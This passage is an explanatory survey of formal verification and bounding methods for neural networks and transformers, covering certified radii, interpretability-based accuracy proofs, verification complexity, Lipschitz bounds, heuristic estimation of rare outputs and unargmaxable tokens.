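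The study reports the largest certified radius for each case, not the share of cases certified at a fixed radius. In a smaller comparison, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and measured how much each method raised the lower bound on a three-layer model's margin. The 2023 softmax bounds raised it by 1.2%, the new planes by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%. These gains are small. Apart from TinyBERT, the models in the study still used normalisation without division.

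### What a certified radius means for text

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few of the vectors within a certified radius may belong to meaningful words. The region also extends equally far in every direction, so it has to stop before the nearest word that changes the answer. If "bad" is closer to "good" than "fine" is, no certified radius around "good" can include "fine". One remedy Liu and colleagues mention is to verify a box around a chosen group of words.

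A proof is hardly necessary if only one word can change. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a 32-word sentence has fewer than a million one-word substitutions, and a computer can try them all, which is how Shi and colleagues found the nearest word that changes the answer. With two substitutions, there are about 450 billion combinations, so a proof becomes worthwhile. But certified radii are smaller when two words are perturbed. For the three-layer Yelp model, the average was 0.035 for two words, compared with 0.072 for one.

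### An MLP that adds up an integral

Linear relaxation works for any weights and requires no understanding of the model. The second approach requires a lot of understanding, but it can cover every input to a task instead of a small region around one input.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. Their attention is fixed, with a weight of ½ on each number, so the MLP's 512 neurons are the only nonlinear part.

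The model represents each number *a* as a point on a circle at the angle *ka*, where *k* is 2π/59 times a whole number. It uses several circles, each with a different whole number, and the model the researchers examined most closely used 12, 18, 21 and 22. Averaging the points for *a* and *b* gives a point at the angle halfway between them, *k*(*a* + *b*)/2. The MLP has to double this angle, because the logit of each possible answer *c* should depend on how close *kc* is to *k*(*a* + *b*).

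Earlier researchers had established that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found out how it does so. Each neuron mainly serves one circle and has its own offset angle φ. It computes the ReLU of cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ), and its output weight for the answer *c* is proportional to cos(*kc* + 2φ). The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

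$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under the curve.

This interpretation allows a bound that doesn't require trying every pair of numbers. Each rectangle has the same height as the curve at its neuron's offset, and the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the error at any other angle is at most twice the distance from that offset. The calculation uses the offsets and the rectangles' widths but not *a*, *b* or *c*, so a single pass over the neurons covers all inputs.

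The researchers measured the error relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. For the four circles, the bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. As with the noise in the Max-of-4 models, much of the gap arises because errors cancel. Rectangles that are too high partly offset neighbours that are too low, and the researchers found no efficient way to account for this. They trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same circle for its input and output. For most circles in those 100 models, the true error was below 0.1, and the median bound for these circles was 0.40.

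None of this proves that a model gives the right answer. On the circle with the whole number 12, an answer that is wrong by 5 gets a logit contribution 99.4% as large as the right answer's, because 5 × 12 is one more than 59. The model relies on the other circles to separate the two answers, and an error bound of half the signal leaves little margin for doing so. The bound also omits some parts of the logits. ReLU can be written as *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and the *x*/2 part disappears from the ideal integral but affects the trained model's logits. Small components at twice each neuron's main frequency also affect them. These contributions help most when *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other on a circle, so that the average of their points is close to the centre and the main signal is weak. Yip and colleagues say that their approach is highly labour-intensive and needs automated tools to be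 practical.

### One check for all 14,400 inputs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives accuracy bounds for networks with a ReLU layer but no attention. The task is to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. There are 120 reorderings, which form the group S₅, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

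In the networks that the researchers understood, the weights contain small sets of vectors, and every reordering of the objects only swaps vectors within each set. The simplest set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors from the set. If the weights followed this pattern exactly, the logit of an answer *z* to the inputs *x* and *y* would depend only on the reordering that remains after undoing *x* and *y* from *z*. For the correct answer, this is always the reordering that leaves every object in place, so the margin would be the same for all 14,400 inputs, and running the network once would be enough to find it.

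The proof builds this idealised network from a description of the structure, finds its margin, and bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. It proves the real network's output correct for any input where the margin exceeds the possible difference. If the description is wrong, the possible difference becomes large and the bound gets worse, but it remains sound. The proof's computation grows with the square of the number of reorderings, while brute force grows with the cube. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

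All 100 trained networks were right on every input, but only 45 got an accuracy bound of at least 95%. About half got a bound of 0%, and the average was 50.4%. Many of the networks with poor bounds departed from the pattern. In some, neurons were missing for certain pairs of vectors, and in others a quantity that should have been constant varied from pair to pair. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average bound of 91.7%.

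The proofs also tested explanations more strictly than experiments on the networks had. Stander and colleagues had earlier explained these networks by dividing the reorderings into blocks within which a neuron's input stays constant, and had supported this by observing the effects of altering parts of the network. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not work that way and saw effects in the same direction. When they turned the block explanation into a proof, the bound was 0% for all 100 networks. They add that this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the way they turned it into a proof may have made the bound lower than necessary.

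### How hard verification is in general

A verifier for all transformers would ideally be sound, meaning that it never proves a false claim, and complete, meaning that it proves every true one. Complexity theory sets limits on such verifiers. The problem usually studied is whether any input makes a given transformer output "yes". Checking many safety properties reduces to this problem. For example, to check that a model accepts only text in which every opening bracket has a partner, one asks whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

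*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* uses a tiling puzzle to prove that no algorithm can answer this question for some classes of transformers. The puzzle gives a set of square tiles, rules for which tiles may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. No algorithm can always decide whether a valid arrangement exists. The researchers construct a transformer that reads a list of tiles, works out the row and column of each, and outputs "yes" only if the whole arrangement obeys the rules. An algorithm that could decide whether this transformer ever outputs "yes" would therefore solve the puzzle. The construction uses position numbers that grow without limit, but it still works if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input length.

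With a fixed number of bits, it becomes decidable whether any input produces "yes". If the position vectors repeat and some input produces "yes", then an input of at most exponential length does too, because longer inputs can be shortened by cutting out stretches, much as Henry and colleagues deleted symbols from long strings. Even a computer that guesses the right input may still need exponential time to check it. If the input is limited to *n* tokens, the problem is NP-complete, like many scheduling and routing problems, when running time is measured against *n* itself.

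Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found an even harder case at fixed precision. In their model, each attention head attends to exactly one position, and a mask can hide all earlier or all later positions from it. They show that a small transformer of this kind can check whether a string lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on in the right order. They use this to construct transformers whose size grows only moderately with a number *N* but whose shortest accepted input has a length of roughly 2 to the power 2^*N*. For *N* = 10, that length is a number with more than 300 digits. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer with an exponential amount of memory can solve. Deciding whether two of these transformers always agree is equally hard. The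 exponential limit on input length from the tile study doesn't apply here, probably because the transformers in that study have no masks and so have less information about the order of distant tokens.

All of these results are about the worst case in a class of transformers. They rule out a verifier that is fast, sound and complete for every setting of the weights, but they don't rule out a short proof about a particular trained model. Researchers designed the weights in the hard cases to check tilings or to count, and training may never produce similar weights. The tile study's hardness proofs also replace softmax with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and it isn't known whether they hold for softmax. These limits don't apply to linear relaxation because it is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to prove a true claim.

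The theorems also give no reason to think that trained models are easy to verify. The networks that combine reorderings were equally accurate and were trained the same way, but the same program succeeded on only about half of them.

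## Carrying bounds through many layers

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. Each block computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them through a residual connection. A proof about the whole model has to bound how much a small difference between two inputs can grow as it passes through these blocks.

Suppose a block turns *x* into *x* + *h*(*x*), and *h* magnifies any difference by at most *k*. The original difference passes through unchanged and *h* adds at most *k* times as much, so the block magnifies the difference by at most 1 + *k*. The next block can magnify the result by the same factor again. Over *L* blocks,

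$$\text{final difference}\;\le\;(1+k)^L\times\text{initial difference}$$

With *k* = 1 and 12 blocks, the factor is 4,096, and a difference of 0.01 can become about 41.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the bound is exact when *h*(*x*) = *x*, because the difference then doubles at every block. But *h*(*x*) = −*x* also has *k* = 1, and that block removes the difference. The bound is usually loose because it assumes that each block stretches most in the direction that the previous block stretched most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged. The same problem made the noise in the Max-of-4 models hard to bound.

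### How far attention can magnify a change

For ordinary attention, no finite *k* covers all possible vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this by looking at a token whose vector is zero. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, the three tokens are 0, *R* and −*R*, and the attention score is the product of two tokens' numbers. The first token's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three and its output is their average, which is 0. If it moves to a tiny number δ, its scores for the other two become δ*R* and −δ*R*. Attention shifts towards *R*, and the output rises by about

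$$\left(\tfrac23R^2+\tfrac13\right)\delta$$

The change is 67 times δ when *R* is 10 and about 667,000 times δ when *R* is 1,000.

Normalisation prevents this in real models. It rescales each vector before attention reads it, so *R* can't exceed a limit set by the trained weights. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a head that reads *n* vectors of length at most *R* is no more than

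$$\sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n}$$

Here *V* is the value matrix, *A* is the matrix that produces the attention scores, and the double bars stand for the largest singular value. The bound grows with the square root of *n* because every position can attend to the same token. Moving that token by 1 then moves all *n* outputs by 1, a total straight-line distance of √*n*.

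Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for BERT and for an untrained GPT-2 on which the constant grew like √*n*. On ordinary text it grew only like the fourth root of *n*, so 16 times as many tokens doubled it instead of quadrupling it. In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant sometimes grew faster than √*n*, apparently because longer inputs had larger vectors even after normalisation.

Measuring only the token that moves furthest removes the dependence on sequence length *n*, because an average can't move further than the vectors in it. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) uses this to derive a bound that depends on the model's width but not on *n*. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, normalised inputs and weight matrices whose largest singular value is 1, the bound is 193 for each head and about 2,300 for all 12 heads together.

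Other bounds take the attention pattern into account. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) showed that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input, where many earlier analyses had used a factor of 1, and that it changes even less when one token gets nearly all the attention. Emadi measures sensitivity as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attention on a group of tokens, chosen to bring *p* as close to one half as possible. If one token has 90% of the attention, the sensitivity is 0.36. With shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, it is 1, the maximum. Emadi trained three language models with 774 million parameters and found that attention became much more concentrated during training, yet at least half of the sampled positions in every layer stayed close to maximum sensitivity. So for many positions, knowing the attention pattern would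 hardly tighten this bound.

Normalisation keeps attention's constant finite, but its own constant is large, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies differences. Emadi bounds this factor by γ/√ε, where γ is the learned scale and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, a common choice, the bound is 316. If normalisation comes before every block and *k* is 1, each block can magnify a difference by a factor of up to 317, and the 24 blocks of a 12-layer model by up to about 10⁶⁰. Proving that the standard deviation never falls below 1 would reduce the factor from 316 to 1, but the proof would need a lower bound on the size of every vector.

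### Training models to have small constants

Developers can also change the model so that the product stays small. Kim and colleagues proposed computing attention scores from the distance between two vectors, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes LipsFormer, which replaces normalisation, attention and residual connections with versions whose constants are easier to bound.

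Newhouse and colleagues went further and limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training. They removed normalisation and replaced the residual connection with a weighted average, so that each of *N* blocks computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,h(x)$$

If *k* is 1, this block doesn't magnify differences. Even if *k* is 2, 12 such blocks magnify them by at most 2.6. But *k* stays small only if the weights and activations do, and keeping them small made the model worse at predicting text. A 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues matched the ordinary model's accuracy only by allowing larger weights, which raised the bound on the Lipschitz constant to 10²⁶⁴. That bound guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input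 changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, a difference too small to represent in the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers that language models normally use.

The true constant is probably far lower. The largest activation in this model over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. A three-layer model with a constant below 2 was about 60% accurate on the smaller task of predicting Shakespeare's text, so small constants are compatible with good performance, at least on easy tasks.

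### An ellipsoid that contains every output

Because normalisation limits the size of what each block reads, one can also bound the logits themselves, over all prompts. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* derives such a bound for models of any depth that normalise the input to every block. The model's final vector is the sum of the starting vector $r_0$ (the token and position vectors) and the updates from all *L* blocks:

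$$h_L=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_L$$

On every prompt, the update from block $\ell$ lies in a ball of some fixed radius $\kappa_\ell$ around zero. The block's input vectors have length at most √*d* times the learned scale, where *d* is the width of the model. Attention averages these vectors, so this limit holds however long the prompt is. The block's matrices and activation function can then increase the length by at most a finite factor.

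The unembedding matrix $W_U$ stretches a ball by different amounts in different directions, which makes it an ellipsoid. Every logit vector that the model can produce therefore lies in the set

$$b+W_UB(\kappa_0)\oplus W_UB(\kappa_1)\oplus\dots\oplus W_UB(\kappa_L)$$

where *b* is a constant vector that some models add to the logits, *B*(κ) is the ball of radius κ, and ⊕ combines two sets by adding every point of one to every point of the other.

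In this bound, the blocks' contributions add rather than multiply, because normalisation resets the size of the vectors before each block. If the starting vector and 24 updates each have length at most 100, the final vector has length at most 2,500, so the final vectors for any two prompts are at most 5,000 apart. A Lipschitz bound of 10⁶⁰ improves on this only when the inputs are less than 5 × 10⁻⁵⁷ apart.

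Since all the balls have the same centre, their sum is a larger ball, and the set of logits is a single ellipsoid. Tracking the directions in which each block can write would give a smaller set.

GPT-2 and many later models also normalise the final vector just before the unembedding, which makes the argument much simpler. If we leave out the learned scale and shift, the final vector has length at most √*d* whatever the blocks do. For any two tokens A and B with weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$, every prompt satisfies

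$$|z_A-z_B|\;\le\;\sqrt d\;\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert$$

This guarantee covers every input to a real model, and a computer can check it almost instantly. With a width of 768, √*d* is 27.7. If two tokens' weight vectors differ by 0.1, their logits differ by at most 2.8, so under plain sampling one token is at most about 16 times as likely as the other.

For most purposes, though, the bound excludes too little. If the two weight vectors differ by 3, one token can be up to 10³⁶ times as likely as the other. The ellipsoid is also symmetric, so if *b* is zero, it contains the mirror image of every real output, in which the least likely token becomes the top choice. The bound therefore can't show that a token is never the top choice, except in the rare cases that the test by Grivas and colleagues already finds.

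### What BlockCert proves and what it measures

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies the rule for combining layers to real language models. The method copies each block into a simple, explicit format and runs the original and the copy on a few recorded prompts. It then produces a certificate, a file listing the differences and digital fingerprints of the weights, so that anyone can repeat the check. In the experiments, the copies used the same weights as the originals, so the differences came only from how the two programs do the arithmetic. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a simpler description of a block would be accurate.

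| Result | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error of copied blocks, GPT-2 small | about 0.0000002 on average | Measured on two prompts |
| Error of five copied blocks, TinyLlama | 0.002 to 0.04 | Measured on ten prompts |
| Error of three copied blocks, Llama-3.2-3B | about 0.01 in total | Measured on the TinyLlama prompts |
| Lipschitz constants of five MLPs, TinyLlama | 1,100 to 1,900 | Proved within a ball of radius 1 |
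| Lipschitz constants of attention in the same blocks, TinyLlama | 100 to 570 | Calculated from the weights, with no region stated |
| How block errors combine | see the formula below | Proved in Lean, if its assumptions hold |

TinyLlama is a small chat model with 22 blocks, where a block is a whole layer. The ten prompts contain 251 tokens in total. Of the figures in the table, Andric certified only the MLP constants over a region of inputs. The attention figures can't hold for all inputs, because Kim and colleagues proved that no finite constant does.

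The theorem in Lean compares a chain of original blocks with a chain of copies. Suppose that copy *i* differs from its original by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every possible input, and that both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_i$. Then the final outputs differ by at most

$$\sum_i\varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}L_j$$

If three blocks each have an error of 0.01 and a constant of 2, the later blocks can magnify the first error to 0.04 and the second to 0.02. The third stays at 0.01, so the total can reach 0.07. Lean verified this reasoning but not the assumptions about TinyLlama. The measured errors cover only the recorded prompts and may not include the largest errors on those prompts. The paper gives 0.0066 as the worst error for block 5, but about 5% of tokens in that block missed the standard for an accurate copy, for which the paper suggests an error of at most 0.01.

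Combining the attention and MLP constants gives a constant between 160,000 and 600,000 for each block. If each of the 22 blocks had a constant of 200,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 10¹⁰⁸. The largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model was 2.13.

Andric scaled the output of the MLP in block 15 down to a third, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final vector by up to 42. On the prompts tested, the six remaining blocks magnified the change about tenfold, far less than the factor of about 10³² obtained by multiplying six constants of 200,000.

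One response is to make the network easier to bound. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress useless noise. Fine-tuning this way doesn't work for noise from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere. Gross suggested arranging those parts systematically, so that a short calculation can show how little they interfere with one another.

### Assuming that errors are unrelated

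Another response is to give up on proof and estimate how large the errors are likely to be. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, proposed a general rule for such estimates. If nothing is known about how two quantities *X* and *Y* are related, assume that the average of their product is the product of their averages:

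$$\mathbb E[XY]\approx\mathbb E[X]\,\mathbb E[Y]$$

Anyone who later finds a relationship between them should revise the estimate.

Mathematicians already use this rule to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would be true for about one number in 191, which suggests about 5,200 pairs below one million. The true count is 8,169. The estimate is low partly because if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30%. Most of the remaining gap is because primes are more common among smaller numbers.

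The same reasoning suggests about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The original calculation contains no sign of this mistake.

For the 12 blocks from before, the rule gives a much smaller answer than the worst case. Suppose *k* is 1 and each block's update changes in a direction unrelated to the difference the block receives. The change and the incoming difference are then roughly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the difference grows by a factor of √2 per block instead of 2, and 0.01 becomes 0.64 instead of 41. But if every block computes *h*(*x*) = *x*, the true answer is 41 and the estimate is 64 times too low. Unlike a sound bound, which can only be wrong in the safe direction, an estimate can be too high or too low. The random-noise calculation for the Max-of-4 model, for example, gave a figure that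 was too low.

Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that applies the rule consistently. Their "heuristic estimator" would always return a number and update it as people supplied arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. They listed six properties the estimator should have, for example that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates, but knew of no algorithm with all six. They did not expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. If two overlooked effects of +10 and −10 cancel, accounting for only one of them makes the estimate worse.

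### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates mainly for rare, harmful outputs, which random testing usually misses. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions are all true. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends on independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

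The same article conjectures a "matching sampling principle". For any kind of network, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network's structure should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a person. By 2025, ARC had algorithms that matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random inputs, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

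An earlier ARC project tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained models. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a model's internals did better than plain sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

The main result so far is for untrained networks made up only of MLP layers. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that starts from a description of the input distribution and never runs the network on an input. It calculates, layer by layer, the neurons' averages, how the neurons vary together and, if more accuracy is needed, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. For example, if a ReLU's input follows a standard bell curve, its output has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If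 a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such outputs, each unrelated to the others and weighted by 0.1, its input has an average of 4 and a variance of 0.34. The algorithm calculates the simpler relationships between neurons from the weights and leaves out most of the more complicated ones.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

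The researchers also estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, they got a typical error below 30%, even for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no such events.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved a theorem about their algorithm for networks with polynomial activation functions and no attention. For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently wide networks, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. But the theorem bounds the error averaged over random choices of the weights, so the estimate for any one network could still be far off. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and the researchers list trained networks as an open problem. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random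 MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually hopes to use these estimates in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Training against a sound upper bound would be safe in principle, because the true frequency can never exceed the bound. Training against an estimate can also find weights for which the estimate is too low, for instance by making three conditions occur together when the estimator treats them as independent. The plan therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate even on weights chosen to make it wrong, which ARC has not yet built.

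## Moving from 64 tokens to a full vocabulary

The Max-of-4 models have a vocabulary of 64 numbers. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has 262,144. Proofs take more computation with a vocabulary this large, even for a one-layer model. Most tokens in these larger vocabularies are words or parts of words, which have no natural order, and nobody can define the right next word as precisely as the largest of four numbers.

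### What the computation would cost

Gross and colleagues did not go beyond 128 tokens. The table extrapolates from their operation counts for 64 tokens, using their formulas for how the number of operations in each proof grows. It assumes that the task is still finding the largest of four numbers and that the model's internal vectors still have 32 coordinates. The last row allows four bytes for each entry of a token-by-token table, such as the QK table.

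| | 64 tokens | 50,257 tokens (GPT-2) | 262,144 tokens (Gemma 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, operations | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10³² |
| Cubic proof, operations | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Basic sub-cubic proof, operations | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Memory for one table | 16 kB | 10 GB | 275 GB |

A chip that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is modest for current AI hardware, would finish the cubic proof in under three minutes for GPT-2's vocabulary and in about six and a half hours for Gemma 3's. Brute force would take 13 million years for GPT-2's vocabulary. Memory isn't an obstacle either, because a program can calculate the tables one block at a time.

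The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the square of the input length, so 1,024 tokens, the most that GPT-2 small accepts, take 65,536 times as much as four tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a proof for 1,024 tokens would take about 10²¹ operations, or four months on the same chip.

But a proof that finishes can still be vacuous. In the Max-of-4 models, attention scores rise by about 78 in total from the smallest number to the largest. If a model spread the same rise over 50,257 numbers, each number would get only 0.16% more attention than the one below it. The gap of four that the sub-cubic proof needed would grow to about 3,200. About 77% of inputs of four random numbers would still have such a gap, compared with 83% for a vocabulary of 64. Among 1,024 random numbers, however, dozens would typically lie within 3,200 of the largest, so the proof would cover almost no inputs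 of that length.

### Words have no single order

The shorter Max-of-K proofs can treat all the numbers well below the largest alike because larger numbers get more attention regardless of the last token. With words, the ranking of tokens by attention changes with the current token, so no single list can describe the attention table. For example, a head that helps to complete "Knesset" should attend to "Israel" when the current token is "K", but doing so would help little when the current token is "the".

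A weaker kind of regularity would also help. If the tokens' vectors lay on a smooth surface, tokens with nearby vectors would behave similarly, and a proof could bound a whole neighbourhood at once. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested for such a surface in GPT-2 and three models with about seven billion parameters, and found strong evidence against it in all four. In GPT-2, the irregular tokens were ones that can occur only at the beginning of a word. The irregular tokens also differed between models with the same vocabulary, so a list made for one model can't be reused for another. The tests looked for breaks in smoothness around individual tokens, so they don't rule out coarser patterns, such as a cluster of first names.

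### No formula for the right next word

Unlike the right next word, the largest number is defined for every possible input, including inputs nobody would type. "The weather today is" has many good continuations, and no continuation of 20 random tokens is right or wrong.

Developers usually score a language model by whether it predicts the token that came next in some collection of text. For a fixed collection, running the model gives the exact score, so there is nothing left to prove, and the score is no guarantee about other text. A guarantee about English in general would need the distribution $\mathcal D$, a formula for how likely every English text is, which would itself be a perfect language model. For now, proofs about language models have to concern narrow tasks with a definite answer, such as closing a bracket.

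Even a precise specification about text has to be translated into tokens, and one text corresponds to many token sequences. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives an example in which the vocabulary is "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat". The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) turns "catt" into "cat" and "t", but the sequences "c", "at", "t" and "c", "a", "t", "t" also spell it. According to *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), the word "Tokens" has 52 token sequences in Llama 2, a language model from Meta. A proof that a model never writes a certain password has to cover all the sequences that spell it.

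One could shrink the input domain by leaving out every sequence the tokenizer never produces. This works for the user's text but not necessarily for the model's reply, which becomes part of the input as the model writes. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports that the share of a model's text with the standard split falls as the model generates more tokens, mostly because of code and languages other than English. Models give non-standard sequences a very low probability, and the "catt" paper shows that setting this probability to zero doesn't make their predictions worse. A developer could therefore enforce the restriction in the sampling code.

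### A token that can never win

A token X is never the top choice if its weight vector $w_X$ lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' weight vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and the model adds no constant to the logits. This guarantee holds for any vocabulary, any number of layers and every prompt. It generalises the case of a token whose weight vector lies inside a triangle formed by three others.

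The proof takes two lines. Because $w_X$ is in the hull, there are weights $a_k\ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy the first line. The second line follows for every final hidden vector *h*:

$$w_X=\sum_{k\ne X}a_k\,w_k$$

$$z_X=h\cdot w_X=\sum_{k\ne X}a_k\,(h\cdot w_k)=\sum_{k\ne X}a_k\,z_k\;\le\;\max_{k\ne X}z_k$$

X can at most tie, and only if all the tokens with a positive weight in the average have the same logit. The rest of the model doesn't matter, because the argument holds for any *h*.

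The same average limits X's probability under plain sampling. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. Dividing by the softmax denominator gives

$$p_X\;\le\;\sum_{k\ne X}a_k\,p_k$$

If a developer replaces X's weight vector with the plain average of all the others, X has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257 on every prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary. A busy chatbot could still produce X many times a day at that probability.

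Some models add a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit, which can allow a token inside the hull to have the highest logit. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional weight vectors of −1, 0 and 1, the middle token's logit is 0, and one of the other two is always at least as high. Giving the middle token a bias of 0.5 makes its logit the highest whenever *h* is between −0.5 and 0.5. A bias can also make it hard for a token on the outside of the hull to have the highest logit. A token with weight 1.01 and bias −10 has a higher logit than one with weight 1 and no bias only when *h* exceeds 1,000, which may never happen in the model.

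The linear programme of Grivas and colleagues covers both situations. It looks for an *h*, with coordinates between −100 and 100, that satisfies

$$(w_k-w_X)\cdot h+(b_k-b_X)<0\quad\text{for every rival }k$$

where $b_k$ is the bias of token *k*. Each condition confines *h* to one side of a flat boundary. The programme finds the largest ball that fits within all the boundaries, so it also shows how far *h* can shift before X stops winning. If no ball fits, X can't win within these limits, up to the precision of the solver.

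This is slow with tens of thousands of competing tokens, so the researchers first try a quick search. It starts with *h* equal to X's weight vector. If some other token wins, the search reflects *h* across the boundary where X and that token tie, and tries again, up to 2,500 times. The linear programme is needed only if X never wins during the search. Checking all 150 models this way took three days on one desktop processor.

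### What the test finds in real models

For the seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, the quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, and every token could be the top prediction. All 13 translation models with excluded tokens came from one group of 32. Most of the excluded tokens were single characters or garbled text. Only two were word stems: "erecti" in a Bulgarian-to-English model, and most of the Russian word for "preliminary" in an English-to-Russian one. A model can still write such words by combining other tokens.

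Results for one model don't carry over to the next. In three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random seed, the quick search failed for 8, 3 and 366 tokens, but the linear programme showed that all of these tokens could win. Grivas (2024) warns in *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* that future language models, or new versions of those tested, could have excluded tokens even though the tested models had none.

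"Glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT models struggle to repeat, are obvious candidates for excluded tokens. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* describes a test on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The test drew three million random vectors *h* and recorded which token scored highest for each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including 85 of 133 known glitch tokens. When random vectors replaced the trained weight vectors, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

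This is weak evidence that many glitch tokens lie inside the hull, because 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary never won either, and those are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, which a working model needs. More likely, the vectors that make these tokens win are rare, and three million samples in 4,096 dimensions missed them. Grivas later checked some glitch tokens and found that they could win.

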